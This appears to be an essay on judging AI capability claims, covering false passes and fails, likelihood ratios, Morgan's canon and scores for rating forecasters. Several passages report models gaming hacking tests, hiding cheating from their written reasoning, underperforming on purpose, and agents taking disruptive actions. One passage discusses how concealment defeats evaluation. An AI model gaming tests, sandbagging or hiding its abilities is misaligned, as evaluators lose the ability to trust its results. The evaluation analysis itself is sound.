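GPT-4o passed by flooding the server with random data, so its pass was a false positive for the claim that it could exploit the intended flaw. But the flood would still work for an attacker who only wanted to knock the server offline, until somebody blocked it. By contrast, o4-mini passed by disabling a safety check, and that workaround would fail as soon as a user ran into the original problem.

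Adverse conditions often involve new questions, less help and only one attempt. They would therefore remove many false passes, but not the failures caused by poor tools or small budgets. When a system's success rate drops in harder conditions, some of the lost successes may never have depended on the ability being tested.

### Telling the causes apart

**Altered items**, like Harding and Sharadin's reworded sums, can expose a memorised answer or a quirk of the test, as when Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank. An alteration can also add a new demand by accident, as the scrambled alphabet shows. It helps to test that demand separately. It also helps to try the altered questions on people, as Hodel and West did to check that their puzzles were valid, but an alteration that is harmless to people may still be an obstacle for a model.

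**Fresh items** are questions that didn't exist when the model was trained. They rule out memorised answers, but as CAISI points out, a model with internet access may still find a solution posted later. Fresh items can also have the same quirks as old ones. If Glazunov and Brand had generated a hundred new programs from the same template, many would probably have had the same easy way to crash.

**Transcript review** means reading the record of what the system did. After a failure, reviewers can see whether it ran out of tokens, misunderstood the instructions or struggled with a tool. After a pass, they can see whether it solved the task in the intended way. They can't rely on the model's own account. In AISI's tests, models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning for 87% of its cheating, and that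 GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of it in 40% of cases. Reviewers therefore have to check what the model did, and even then an answer it recalled from training may look just like one it worked out.

**Repeated elicitation** tests the same system again with better prompts, better tools or a bigger budget. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the remaining failures may only mean that the model needed a bigger budget. A flat score is harder to interpret because, as McFadyen and colleagues warn, a time limit or a cap on steps can also make scores level off. One sentence missing from the prompt had held Gemini 1.5 Flash back even with Naptime's tools. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance.

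More generous elicitation can also create false passes. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions and, in one version of their experiment, told the model whether each answer was correct. Any model could pass a four-option multiple-choice question by trying every option, so they left out the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. In another version, they told the model only that they had saved its answer. Comparing the two versions helps show how much a model depends on being told when it is right.

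## Is a pass stronger evidence than a fail?

Suppose a law firm wants to know whether an AI system can find traps in contracts. A lawyer writes a contract in which a clause near the end cancels a right granted near the start, and asks the system to look for problems. If the system finds the clause, it can find at least one such trap. If it misses the clause, it might still find it with a clearer request, more time or some training on similar contracts.

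The main reason to trust passes more than fails is that a system has a capability if it succeeds under at least one set of conditions, but lacks the capability only if it fails under every set, including those nobody has thought of.

### Turing's unfair game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which. He admitted that the game might be weighted too heavily against the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would soon give himself away by doing sums slowly and badly, and a machine that thinks might likewise lose because it thinks very differently from a person. Turing called this a very strong objection, but it applies only to machines that lose. If a machine could play the game well anyway, he wrote, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

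The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* lists other ways for an intelligent creature to fail, such as refusing to play games of pretence or following different conventions of conversation. Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti took the opposite view in 2020, that failing the test shows that an AI isn't intelligent, but passing doesn't show that it is. The entry suggests that they probably have a different test in mind.

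Passing isn't quite proof either. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a creature, now known as Blockhead, that looks up a stored response to everything that could happen to it. It would behave exactly like a person, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. However, a table covering just 50 conversational exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. A real machine that passed would have to be doing something cleverer than looking up answers, though it might still be faking in some other way.

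The encyclopedia treats the result as a matter of degree. Doing well in many long games against skilled questioners is much stronger evidence of intelligence than fooling one novice for five minutes.

### Floors without ceilings

Barnett and Thiergart argue that the same imbalance applies to AI testing in general, and that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper bound. Better tools or further training may turn a failure into a success, as when GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows went from 5% to 71%. A system may also learn during a task, so one that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might still pick up what it lacks from material it comes across while attempting the whole task.

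Completing a task doesn't conclusively establish the capability it was meant to test. GPT-4o, for example, passed one of CAISI's hacking tests by flooding a server instead of exploiting the flaw. Those who call a pass conclusive also accept that it isn't clear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. A pass therefore gives a firm lower bound on capability only for tasks and conditions like the tested ones.

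Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what must be true before failing a safety test supports the claim that a model can't cause harm:

- The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
- Nobody could cause the harm without being able to do the test task. If there is a route that avoids the task, failing the task doesn't rule the harm out.
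- The evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities well enough.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is that people will misuse a model. Evaluators then only have to be better than those people at drawing out the model's abilities, and they can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. The claim is then only that nobody likely to try could make the model do the task, rather than that nothing could. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the assumptions for an AI system that causes harm on its own initiative, because the system might use abilities that no evaluator knows how to bring out.

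The law firm can narrow its claim too. It can gather good evidence that the system doesn't find traps with any set-up its own staff could manage, which is all it needs to know before deciding whether to buy. It will probably never be able to rule out that some other set-up would let the system find them.

### How much does each result count?

These arguments concern what would *prove* a claim. Most test results prove nothing and only make a claim more or less likely. The likelihood ratio measures by how much. Let *a* be the chance that a system with the capability passes the test, and *b* the chance that a system without it passes. Then

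strength of a pass, for the capability = *a* / *b*

strength of a fail, against the capability = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*)

Suppose the law firm gives the system only one minute per contract. In this *rushed test*, 60% of capable systems find the trap, and 5% of incapable ones find it by luck. A pass favours the capability by 60/5, or 12 to 1. A fail counts against it by only 95/40, or about 2.4 to 1, because 40% of capable systems also fail.

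Now suppose the firm allows plenty of time and writes excellent prompts, but takes its contract from a textbook whose answers are online. In this *leaked test*, 98% of capable systems pass, but so do 40% of incapable ones. A pass is therefore only 98/40, or about 2.5 to 1, evidence for capability, while a fail is 60/2, or 30 to 1, evidence against it, because only 2% of capable systems fail.

If the firm starts out thinking that the system is equally likely to have the capability or lack it, the results should change its mind as follows:

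| Test | Result | Strength of evidence | Chance of capability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed | Pass | 12 to 1 for | 92% |
| Rushed | Fail | 2.4 to 1 against | 30% |
| Leaked | Pass | 2.5 to 1 for | 71% |
| Leaked | Fail | 30 to 1 against | 3% |

So whether a pass is stronger than a fail depends on the test. The general condition is simple. A pass is stronger when

*a* / *b* > (1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*)

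Multiplying out and rearranging gives

(*a* − *b*) × (1 − *a* − *b*) > 0

In any useful test *a* is larger than *b*, so the condition holds exactly when 1 − *a* is larger than *b*. This means that **a pass is stronger evidence than a fail when capable systems fail more often than incapable systems pass.** That is true of the rushed test, where 40% of capable systems fail and 5% of incapable ones pass, but not of the leaked test, where the figures are 2% and 40%.

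Which result is stronger evidence is therefore a factual question about each test. A pass must have been stronger evidence than a fail on Meta's original buffer-overflow test, because GPT-4 Turbo failed nearly all of it for lack of tools. A fail is probably stronger evidence on a famous set of exam questions that models have memorised. Evaluators rarely know *a* and *b* exactly, but they can estimate them by running the test on systems whose abilities they have already established another way.

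How confident the firm should be depends on its starting opinion as well as the likelihood ratio. If only one system in 100 can find traps, a pass in the rushed test raises the chance from 1% to just 11%. Several weak results can also amount to strong evidence. If the fails are independent, three in the rushed test have a combined likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1 against the capability, which is slightly stronger than one pass in favour.

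### Can one result count and the other not?

Some people go further and lower their opinion of an AI system whenever it fails a test but never raise it when it passes. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, objects that this policy breaks a basic principle of probability called reflection. Under this principle, a person's present confidence should equal the average of the confidence levels they expect to have after the test, weighted by how likely each result is. Someone who knows that the test can only lower their confidence should therefore lower it now, without running the test.

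The rushed test satisfies the principle. Starting from even odds, the firm has a 32.5% chance of seeing a pass, which would raise its confidence by about 42 percentage points, and a 67.5% chance of seeing a fail, which would lower it by about 20. Multiplied by their chances, the rise and the fall are equal, so a pass can shift the firm's confidence more than a fail only if it is less likely.

The same principle also rules out counting a pass as evidence while ignoring a fail. If a pass would make the firm more confident that the system can find traps, a fail must make it at least a little less confident. "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong as a general rule, although the evidence may be too weak to act on.

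### Claims of dependability

A fail becomes the stronger evidence when the firm wants to know whether it can depend on the system. One genuine miss refutes the claim that the system always finds the trap, but no finite number of successes can prove that claim, because the system might miss the trap in the next contract.

A more realistic claim allows for rare mistakes. Suppose a dependable system misses one trap in 1,000 and an undependable one misses one in 20. Finding a trap then favours dependability by 99.9/95, or about 1.05 to 1, while missing one favours undependability by 5/0.1, or 50 to 1. The system would have to find 78 traps to offset one miss. The rule from the previous calculation still applies, because dependable systems fail far less often than undependable ones succeed.

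People who think passes deserve more weight are often asking whether the system can do the task at all. A partner deciding whether to stop checking the system's work needs to know how reliably it does the task, and so should pay more attention to its fails.

### Lessons from animal minds

Psychologists who study animals have traditionally worried more about reading too much into successes than into failures. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan laid down a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that psychologists should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. A dog that opens a gate, for example, may understand how latches work, or it may have knocked the latch up by accident one day and repeated what worked. Under the canon, psychologists should prefer the second explanation. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* argues that psychologists have long mistaken the canon for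 a rule in favour of simple explanations. Morgan denied that a simple explanation was more likely to be true.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes another reading of the canon, as a safeguard against researchers' tendency to see human qualities in animals. Researchers must show that basic mechanisms can't explain an action before they credit the animal with more sophisticated ones.

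Likelihood ratios help separate what is right in the canon from what is doubtful. If a dog that knows nothing about latches would open the gate just as often as one that understands them, the likelihood ratio is 1. Opening the gate is then no evidence of understanding, as the canon implies, but it is no evidence against understanding either. Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, therefore favours a weak version of the canon, on which researchers should stay agnostic when either explanation fits. He notes that many psychologists use a stronger version that assumes the lower explanation until someone rules it out. That assumption needs other support, such as knowledge that the higher faculty is rare.

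The philosopher Elliott Sober and others have criticised the canon on similar grounds. They argue that wrongly denying that an animal has an ability is no better than wrongly crediting it with one, so researchers should prefer the explanation that the evidence supports best. As Sober put it, "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". Yet Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* argues that the canon still has a strong hold on the study of animal minds. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* offers a different solution, in which researchers with opposite biases compete and the field as a whole benefits. AI evaluators could similarly have one team try to make a model pass while another looks for explanations of every pass that don't involve the ability being tested.

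Buckner is most concerned about "anthropofabulation", his term for judging animals by an exaggerated idea of what people can do. The canon does nothing to prevent this bias. His main example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees have had some success at taking account of what a rival can see, but have largely failed to do the same for a partner. Sceptics such as Daniel Povinelli say that a genuine theory of mind must work across very different situations. But Povinelli concedes that people don't use such a general ability in most of their everyday dealings. A chimpanzee could therefore fail to meet the sceptics' standard and still have much the same ability that people normally rely on.

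The tests may also favour people. Buckner cites a 2007 review by Christophe Boesch, which found that experiments compared free-ranging humans with captive chimpanzees, and humans whose parents were nearby with apes whose parents were not. Buckner's remedy, taken from David Hume, is to hold people and animals to the same standard.

### The same scrutiny for passes and fails

Millière and Rathkopf make a similar complaint about research on language models. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, which the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

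Researchers can also dismiss passes unfairly. Millière and Rathkopf use "mechanistic chauvinism" to mean dismissing a success because the model achieved it differently from how a human would. They would credit a model with the ability to add if it had a general method, however strange, but not if it had only memorised a huge table of sums. The table is useless for sums it doesn't contain, so evaluators can often tell the two apart with new questions.

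Millière and Rathkopf conclude that later findings can overturn the evidence from either a success or a failure. That is a good reason to look equally hard for other explanations of each, but not to give them equal weight. An impartial evaluator who knew about the leaked test would still trust a fail on it far more than a pass.

Rushing takes on a subtler way of discounting passes, which he finds in the work of critics of language models such as Emily Bender and Gary Marcus. On this rule, behaviour is no evidence of a mental ability such as understanding unless the system also has some special feature, such as a connection between its words and the things they refer to. He proves that the rule has an absurd consequence:

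1. Among systems with the feature, a pass makes understanding more likely.
2. Among systems without it, a fail makes understanding less likely, so a pass must make it more likely there too.
3. Yet according to the rule, a pass makes no difference when nobody knows which systems have the feature.
4. That is possible only if passes are more common among the systems that are less likely to understand, which are the ones without the feature.

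Failing the test would then be better evidence of the special feature than passing it. Critics can still argue that a particular test is easy to pass without understanding, but they then have to say how easy by estimating *b*.

### A theorem about imitation

A mathematical result from October 2026 gives limited further support to the claim that a pass is stronger evidence than a fail. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) describes each system by which inputs it can tell apart, and proves that a system making finer distinctions can imitate one making coarser distinctions, but not the reverse.

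His example is a judge who marks worked solutions to arithmetic problems by looking only at the final digit. The judge sends a solution to a system and accepts any reply with the same final digit. A careful system notices whether the reasoning in the solution is sound, but it can still reply every time with a sound solution that ends in that digit. A system that never looks at the reasoning might do the same, so the judge can't tell the two systems apart.

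A system that can tell an 8 from a 3 can still ignore the difference, but a system that misreads every 8 as a 3 can't respond to it. Two otherwise identical solutions, one ending in 3 and the other in 8, look the same to the second system, so it has to send the same reply to both, and the judge will reject at least one of those replies.

Turing similarly pointed out in 1950 that a digital computer with enough storage and speed could mimic any machine that moves between definite states, and that a questioner could not tell the copy from the original.

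Mahran's proof rests on several assumptions:

- **No memory.** A system's reply depends only on what it perceives in the current input, and the same input always gets the same reply. If replies are partly random, a system that confuses two inputs has at most a one in four chance of passing on both, and less than one in 1,000 if the judge tries the pair five times.
- **All-or-nothing distinctions.** A system either tells two inputs apart or doesn't. Real systems may half-notice a difference.
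- **A competent imitator.** The finer system knows how the coarser one would behave and can work out the right replies. The theorem shows that suitable replies exist, not that any actual system can find them or wants to.
- **The right questions.** The judge tries both of the inputs that the coarser system confuses, and no single reply is acceptable for both. The only way to guarantee this is to try every input, which is impossible in practice.

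Under these assumptions, a system that can't make a distinction never passes a full test of it. In the earlier notation, *b* is zero, so a pass is proof that the system can make the distinction. A fail is proof of confusion only if the system is cooperating. Mahran concludes that anyone who infers from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that it is cooperating.

However, the theorem guarantees only that a pass is sound evidence that a system can tell things apart. A task requires this, but most evaluators want to know whether the system can do the task itself. Mahran counts copying and looking things up as ways of telling things apart. An AI system that recites leaked answers recognises which contract is which, so its pass is consistent with the theorem even if it couldn't find a trap in a new contract.

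It also shows why distrusting every failure won't expose a system that is hiding its abilities. An evaluator who took each failure on the judge's full test as a sign of concealment would accuse every system that honestly confuses two digits, and would never catch a careful system that imitates the judge's limited view.

Even a modest chance of concealment can make a fail much weaker evidence. Suppose one capable system in ten hides its ability and always fails the leaked test. The share of capable systems that fail then rises from 2% to about 12%, and the strength of a fail as evidence against the capability drops to about 5 to 1, from 30 to 1. The firm could not recover all the lost strength by improving the test in other ways, because no fail can be stronger than 10 to 1 as long as a tenth of capable systems fail on purpose.

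A more discerning judge is better at detecting clumsy imitation. If a colleague checked the reasoning while the judge checked the digits, a cooperative system could prove to the colleague that it notices flawed reasoning. But a system that consistently imitated one that ignores the reasoning would still look exactly like a system that really does ignore it.

The theorem covers only tests of an unmodified model, so modifying the model can reveal more. Mahran discusses a 2025 experiment in which Cameron Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. Noise normally lowers a model's score, but in models told to underperform it raised the score significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test, probably because it disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the ability. Tice and colleagues warn that the effect may be weaker on harder tests. So if a model still fails with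 noise added, the failure is stronger evidence of inability on an easy test than on a hard one.

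## Should those who judge AI capability get more credit for correct positives?

Likelihood ratios show how far a test result should change somebody's mind, but not whose judgement to trust. AI companies, testing institutes, academics and journalists all say what AI systems can and can't do. Comparing their judgement requires scoring each one's whole record, including mistakes. Meteorologists faced the same problem in 1884 and still use the scores that came out of it.

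### Sergeant Finley's tornadoes

From March to May 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, predicted twice a day whether there would be tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Finley predicted a tornado** | 28 | 72 |
| **Finley predicted no tornado** | 23 | 2,680 |

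Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert thought Finley's mistake was to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare.

Yet Finley clearly knew something about when tornadoes would occur. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts, compared with 1.8% of all his forecasts, and he predicted 28 of the 51 that occurred. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado helps nobody. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a modern equivalent, an expert so reliably dismissive that he could be replaced by a rock with "NOTHING EVER CHANGES OR IS INTERESTING" carved on it.

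Accuracy is still popular, though. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) cites an analysis of studies of classification programs, in which about 97% of the results were error rates, or one minus accuracy.

### Gilbert's score and the F1 score

Gilbert's remedy was to leave out the correct negatives:

hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) = 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.23

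This formula rewards a forecaster for correctly predicting tornadoes without raising too many false alarms. Someone who always says "no tornado" scores zero. Murphy notes that later meteorologists reinvented the formula at least twice, as the "threat score" and the "critical success index".

Machine-learning researchers use a close relative, the F1 score. It combines *precision* (the share of positive judgements that are right, here 28 out of 100) and *recall* (the share of real cases caught, here 28 out of 51) using a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

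F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses) = 56 / 151 = 0.37

*F\*: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) shows that dividing F1 by 2 − F1 gives Gilbert's score, so the two measures always rank judges in the same order. As *Evaluation* (2020) points out, changing the number of correct negatives does not affect F1.

Giving more credit for correct positives sometimes makes sense. A fraud investigator shouldn't get credit for each of the million honest payments she didn't flag. But in medical diagnosis, telling healthy people that they are healthy is part of the job.

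Gilbert didn't think his score was fair, because it depends on how common the event is. If he counted "no tornado" as the event to predict, the same forecasts scored 0.97. He proposed a second version that subtracts the hits a forecaster would get by luck. Finley would have got only about two hits that way, so his score barely changes, from 0.23 to 0.22, but it is now the same whichever event Gilbert counts.

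### Peirce's score

In November 1884 the philosopher C. S. Peirce published another solution. His score is the share of tornadoes that the forecaster caught, minus the share of quiet periods in which he raised a false alarm:

28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52

Peirce derived it by imagining that an infallible forecaster makes a fraction *i* of the predictions and a random guesser makes the rest. If the guesser says "tornado" a fraction *r* of the time, then the two together say "tornado"

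- before a real tornado, *i* + (1 − *i*) × *r* of the time
- before a quiet period, (1 − *i*) × *r* of the time

The difference between these is *i*. Finley's results are therefore what we would expect if an infallible forecaster had made 52% of his predictions and a guesser had made the other 48%.

Anyone who guesses at random, always answers "yes" or always answers "no" scores zero on average. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026) recommends the score for rare events partly for this reason.

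But when events are rare, false alarms barely lower Peirce's score. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a guide from an Australian weather research centre, notes that the score then depends almost entirely on the share of events caught. Each extra tornado that Finley caught would have added 1/51 to his score, and each extra false alarm would have subtracted only 1/2,752. He could have raised 53 more false alarms for every extra tornado caught and still increased his score. Doubling his false alarms to 144 would have lowered his Peirce score from 0.52 to 0.50, but his Gilbert score from 0.23 to 0.14.

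The Peirce score can therefore be high even when many positives are wrong. Hand, Christen and Ziyad imagine a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent payments and 99% of honest ones, which would give it a Peirce score of 0.98. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the payments it flags are honest.

### When "it can" is the easy answer

Suppose a hospital group asks an adviser each year which of 100 proposed uses of AI would work in its wards. In the first year the proposals are ambitious, and only ten would work. The adviser approves seven of those ten, but also nine of the 90 that wouldn't work. The next year the proposals are routine, and 90 would work. The adviser rejects seven of the ten that wouldn't work, but also nine of the 90 that would.

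| List | Judge | Accuracy | Gilbert | F1 | Peirce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | Adviser | 88% | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Ambitious | Always "it cannot" | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | Adviser | 88% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Routine | Always "it can" | 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 |

Every score except accuracy reveals the lack of skill in a judge who always gives the easy answer on the ambitious list, "it cannot". But on the routine list, where the easy answer is "it can", Gilbert's score and F1 both rank a judge who always says so above the adviser. The most useful thing the adviser did that year was to warn the hospital about seven ideas that would have failed, and neither score counts those warnings because they are correct negatives. Anyone who gives extra credit for correct positives on every list will undervalue such warnings in the same way.

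Peirce's score works on each list separately, but it is misleading if the hospital combines them. A judge who says "it cannot" to every ambitious idea and "it can" to every routine one would score 0.80 on the combined list of 200, compared with the adviser's 0.76, despite knowing only which list each idea came from. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle made a similar complaint about Finley's percentages in 1888. He thought it was worthless to average results from different kinds of prediction.

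### Credit for surprise

The logarithmic score avoids this problem by comparing each judgement with what a sensible person would have said knowing only the list. The judge has to give a probability instead of a yes or no. Let *b* be the *base rate*, the share of ideas on the list that work, and *p* the judge's probability that a particular idea works. Then

credit if it works = log₂(*p* / *b*)

credit if it doesn't = log₂((1 − *p*) / (1 − *b*))

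The units are bits. A judge earns one bit by giving the right answer twice the probability that the base rate gave it.

| List | Judgement | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious (10% work) | 80% sure it can | +3.0 | −2.2 |
| Ambitious (10% work) | 95% sure it cannot | +0.08 | −1.0 |
| Routine (90% work) | 95% sure it can | +0.08 | −1.0 |
| Routine (90% work) | 80% sure it cannot | +3.0 | −2.2 |

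On the ambitious list, the bold correct positive earns nearly 40 times as much credit as the safe correct negative. The reverse is true on the routine list, and on a list where half the ideas work, equally confident correct positives and negatives earn the same. Credit depends on how surprising a correct judgement was, whether positive or negative. People who want to give correct positives more credit are therefore right as long as most of the feats under discussion are still beyond AI.

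A judge can't score well by being bold about everything. Someone who was 80% sure that each of the 100 ambitious ideas would work would earn 30 bits from the ten that did and lose about 195 on the rest. Repeating the base rate earns zero, which seems fair. A judge who declares any outcome certain, including by saying that an idea will never work, loses an infinite number of bits if wrong even once.

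It also pays to be honest. If the judge really believes that the chance of success is *q*, the expected credit, leaving out a part that doesn't depend on the answer, is

*q* × log₂ *p* + (1 − *q*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

This is highest when *p* = *q*, so a judge who exaggerates expects to lose by it.

Finley didn't give probabilities, but we can treat each of his tornado forecasts as a 28% chance of a tornado and each of his no-tornado forecasts as a 0.9% chance, since that is how often tornadoes followed them. Each hit then scores 3.9 bits and each correct negative about 0.014, roughly 280 times less. The correct negatives still add up to 38 bits, compared with 110 for the hits, because there were so many of them.

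The hard part is choosing the base rate. In 1889 the meteorologist H. H. Clayton argued that forecasts have value only if they beat what anyone could say from well-known facts about the local climate. For AI, the equivalent of those facts is what informed people already believed. If everybody expects the next model to pass some exam, predicting that it will pass deserves little credit, even if the model can't do most of the other things on the list. The scorer should write down the base rate before the results come in, because almost anything can look obvious afterwards.

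### Do correct positives last longer?

Another argument for favouring correct positives is that they usually stay true, because people rarely lose a method once they have it. A correct claim that AI can't do something stops being true when somebody builds a better system or finds a better method. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, says people have a long record of claiming that AI will never do something, after which it does.

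There is some case for giving correct positives more credit, since someone reading a two-year-old report on AI will probably find its positives more useful than its negatives. But a negative that has gone out of date wasn't necessarily wrong. The later jump in scores on the Remote Labor Index, for example, doesn't change what the agents of 2025 could do. A judge who says "no current system can do this" deserves to lose credit if someone then gets a system from that time to do it with better prompts. A later system's success should count against the judge only if the claim was a forecast, such as "AI will never do this".

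Positives also last partly because people word them vaguely. "AI can handle refunds" leaves out which system, which customers and how often, so a single success makes it true permanently. Clayton complained in 1891 that forecasters got full marks for vague predictions as well as definite ones. The claim that a company's agent correctly handles 95% of refund requests from its real customers is more specific, and could easily become false when the company changes its products or fraudsters learn how to trick the agent. Likewise, a method of breaking into a network stops working once the owner fixes the vulnerability.

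If most negative judgements soon become false, one that stays true is surprising. Suppose AI masters 60% of the feats on some list within two years. Relative to that base rate, a correct 80% prediction that a particular feat would stay out of reach earns 1 bit, while a correct 80% prediction that AI would master another earns about 0.4. A lasting negative therefore deserves more credit when AI improves faster.

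Companies also make positive judgements when they decide what to hand over to AI, and they soon reverse some of them. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), summarising a report in Ars Technica, describes Meta's abandoned effort to become "AI-native". The company had planned to shrink some teams by 60%, and its AI agents took "large-scale, disruptive actions". Companies drop reorganisations for many reasons, so we can't attribute the whole reversal to the agents. But the planners evidently expected more from the agents than they delivered in everyday work.

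### Eighteen months of forecasts

The best recent evidence that people underrate positives is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In it, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Some of the forecasts came from a panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that has been surveying people about AI since June 2025. The panel includes "superforecasters", most of whom earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency.

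| What they forecast | Who | Forecast for end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard maths test | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

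Todd was more optimistic about both tests than most of the panel, but he was still far too cautious. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, though not by much, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a famous problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. If the September solution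 holds up, someone who had said 50% would have earned 2.8 bits more than he did on the logarithmic score. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted this progress. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves a lot of credit for that forecast, though one bold success is only a short track record.

Todd grades his own forecasts, and some of them were informal remarks that he later turned into numbers, but he grades strictly. He counts three of his five formal forecasts as within the range he gave and two as much too slow. He also admits that his prediction of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

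A bigger problem is that the forecasts weren't independent. Todd blames much of his error on not knowing in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would continue. It did, so he underestimated progress in both mathematics and programming. Because these two misses had the same cause, they are closer to one mistake than two.

Reviews of other periods also give mixed results. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 settled questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey of 352 AI scientists six years later and concluded that their forecasts were, on the whole, "just right". But Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in 2022 experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical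 Olympiad in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025.

The result also depends on whose forecasts the reviewer picks. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the one about the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four were too optimistic, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five forecasts are far too few to conclude much from, and the loudest predictions are likely to be extreme. But someone who read only this list would get the opposite impression to Todd's.

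Correct positives may not always deserve more credit, even if Todd is right about the period he covers. They deserved a lot in 2025 because hardly anyone expected them. If forecasters now expect faster progress, the next correct positive will be less surprising and should earn less credit.

### One scenario, two verdicts

Most of the capability forecasts that Todd scored concern tests with clear answers, which are favourable conditions. One exception is the forecast, which he shared with most forecasters, that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. This negative forecast has been correct so far, but it was unsurprising.

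Todd also counts *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress, among the most accurate forecasts. He says events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. *AI 2027* forecast that the biggest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

Naam, by contrast, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the same scenario greatly overestimates how long a task AI can complete in real research work. He compares it with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario implied. Extrapolating METR's measurements gave a similar overestimate. METR mostly uses tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier.

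This is a clear case of a positive judgement that was too generous in adverse conditions, although Naam is only one commentator and two companies' internal records may not be typical. The mistake was to assume that AI's ability on tidy tasks would carry over to untidy ones. The case doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

Todd and Naam can both be right, because they are judging forecasters on different questions. A forecaster may have an excellent record on benchmarks and a poor one on ordinary work, and the hospital group would be hiring its adviser for the ordinary work. The group should ask candidates how often they were right about systems that people had put to use, and how many of those answers surprised anyone.

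## How should the stakes change the weight given to each verdict?

A judge's record helps people decide how far to believe a verdict, but not how sure they must be before acting on it. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Evidence never makes either claim certain, so somebody has to decide when there is enough, and Rudner thought this was an ethical decision. He wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the claim that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

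The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*. Anyone who judges what an AI system can do takes this risk, whatever the verdict.

### Should evaluators just report a probability?

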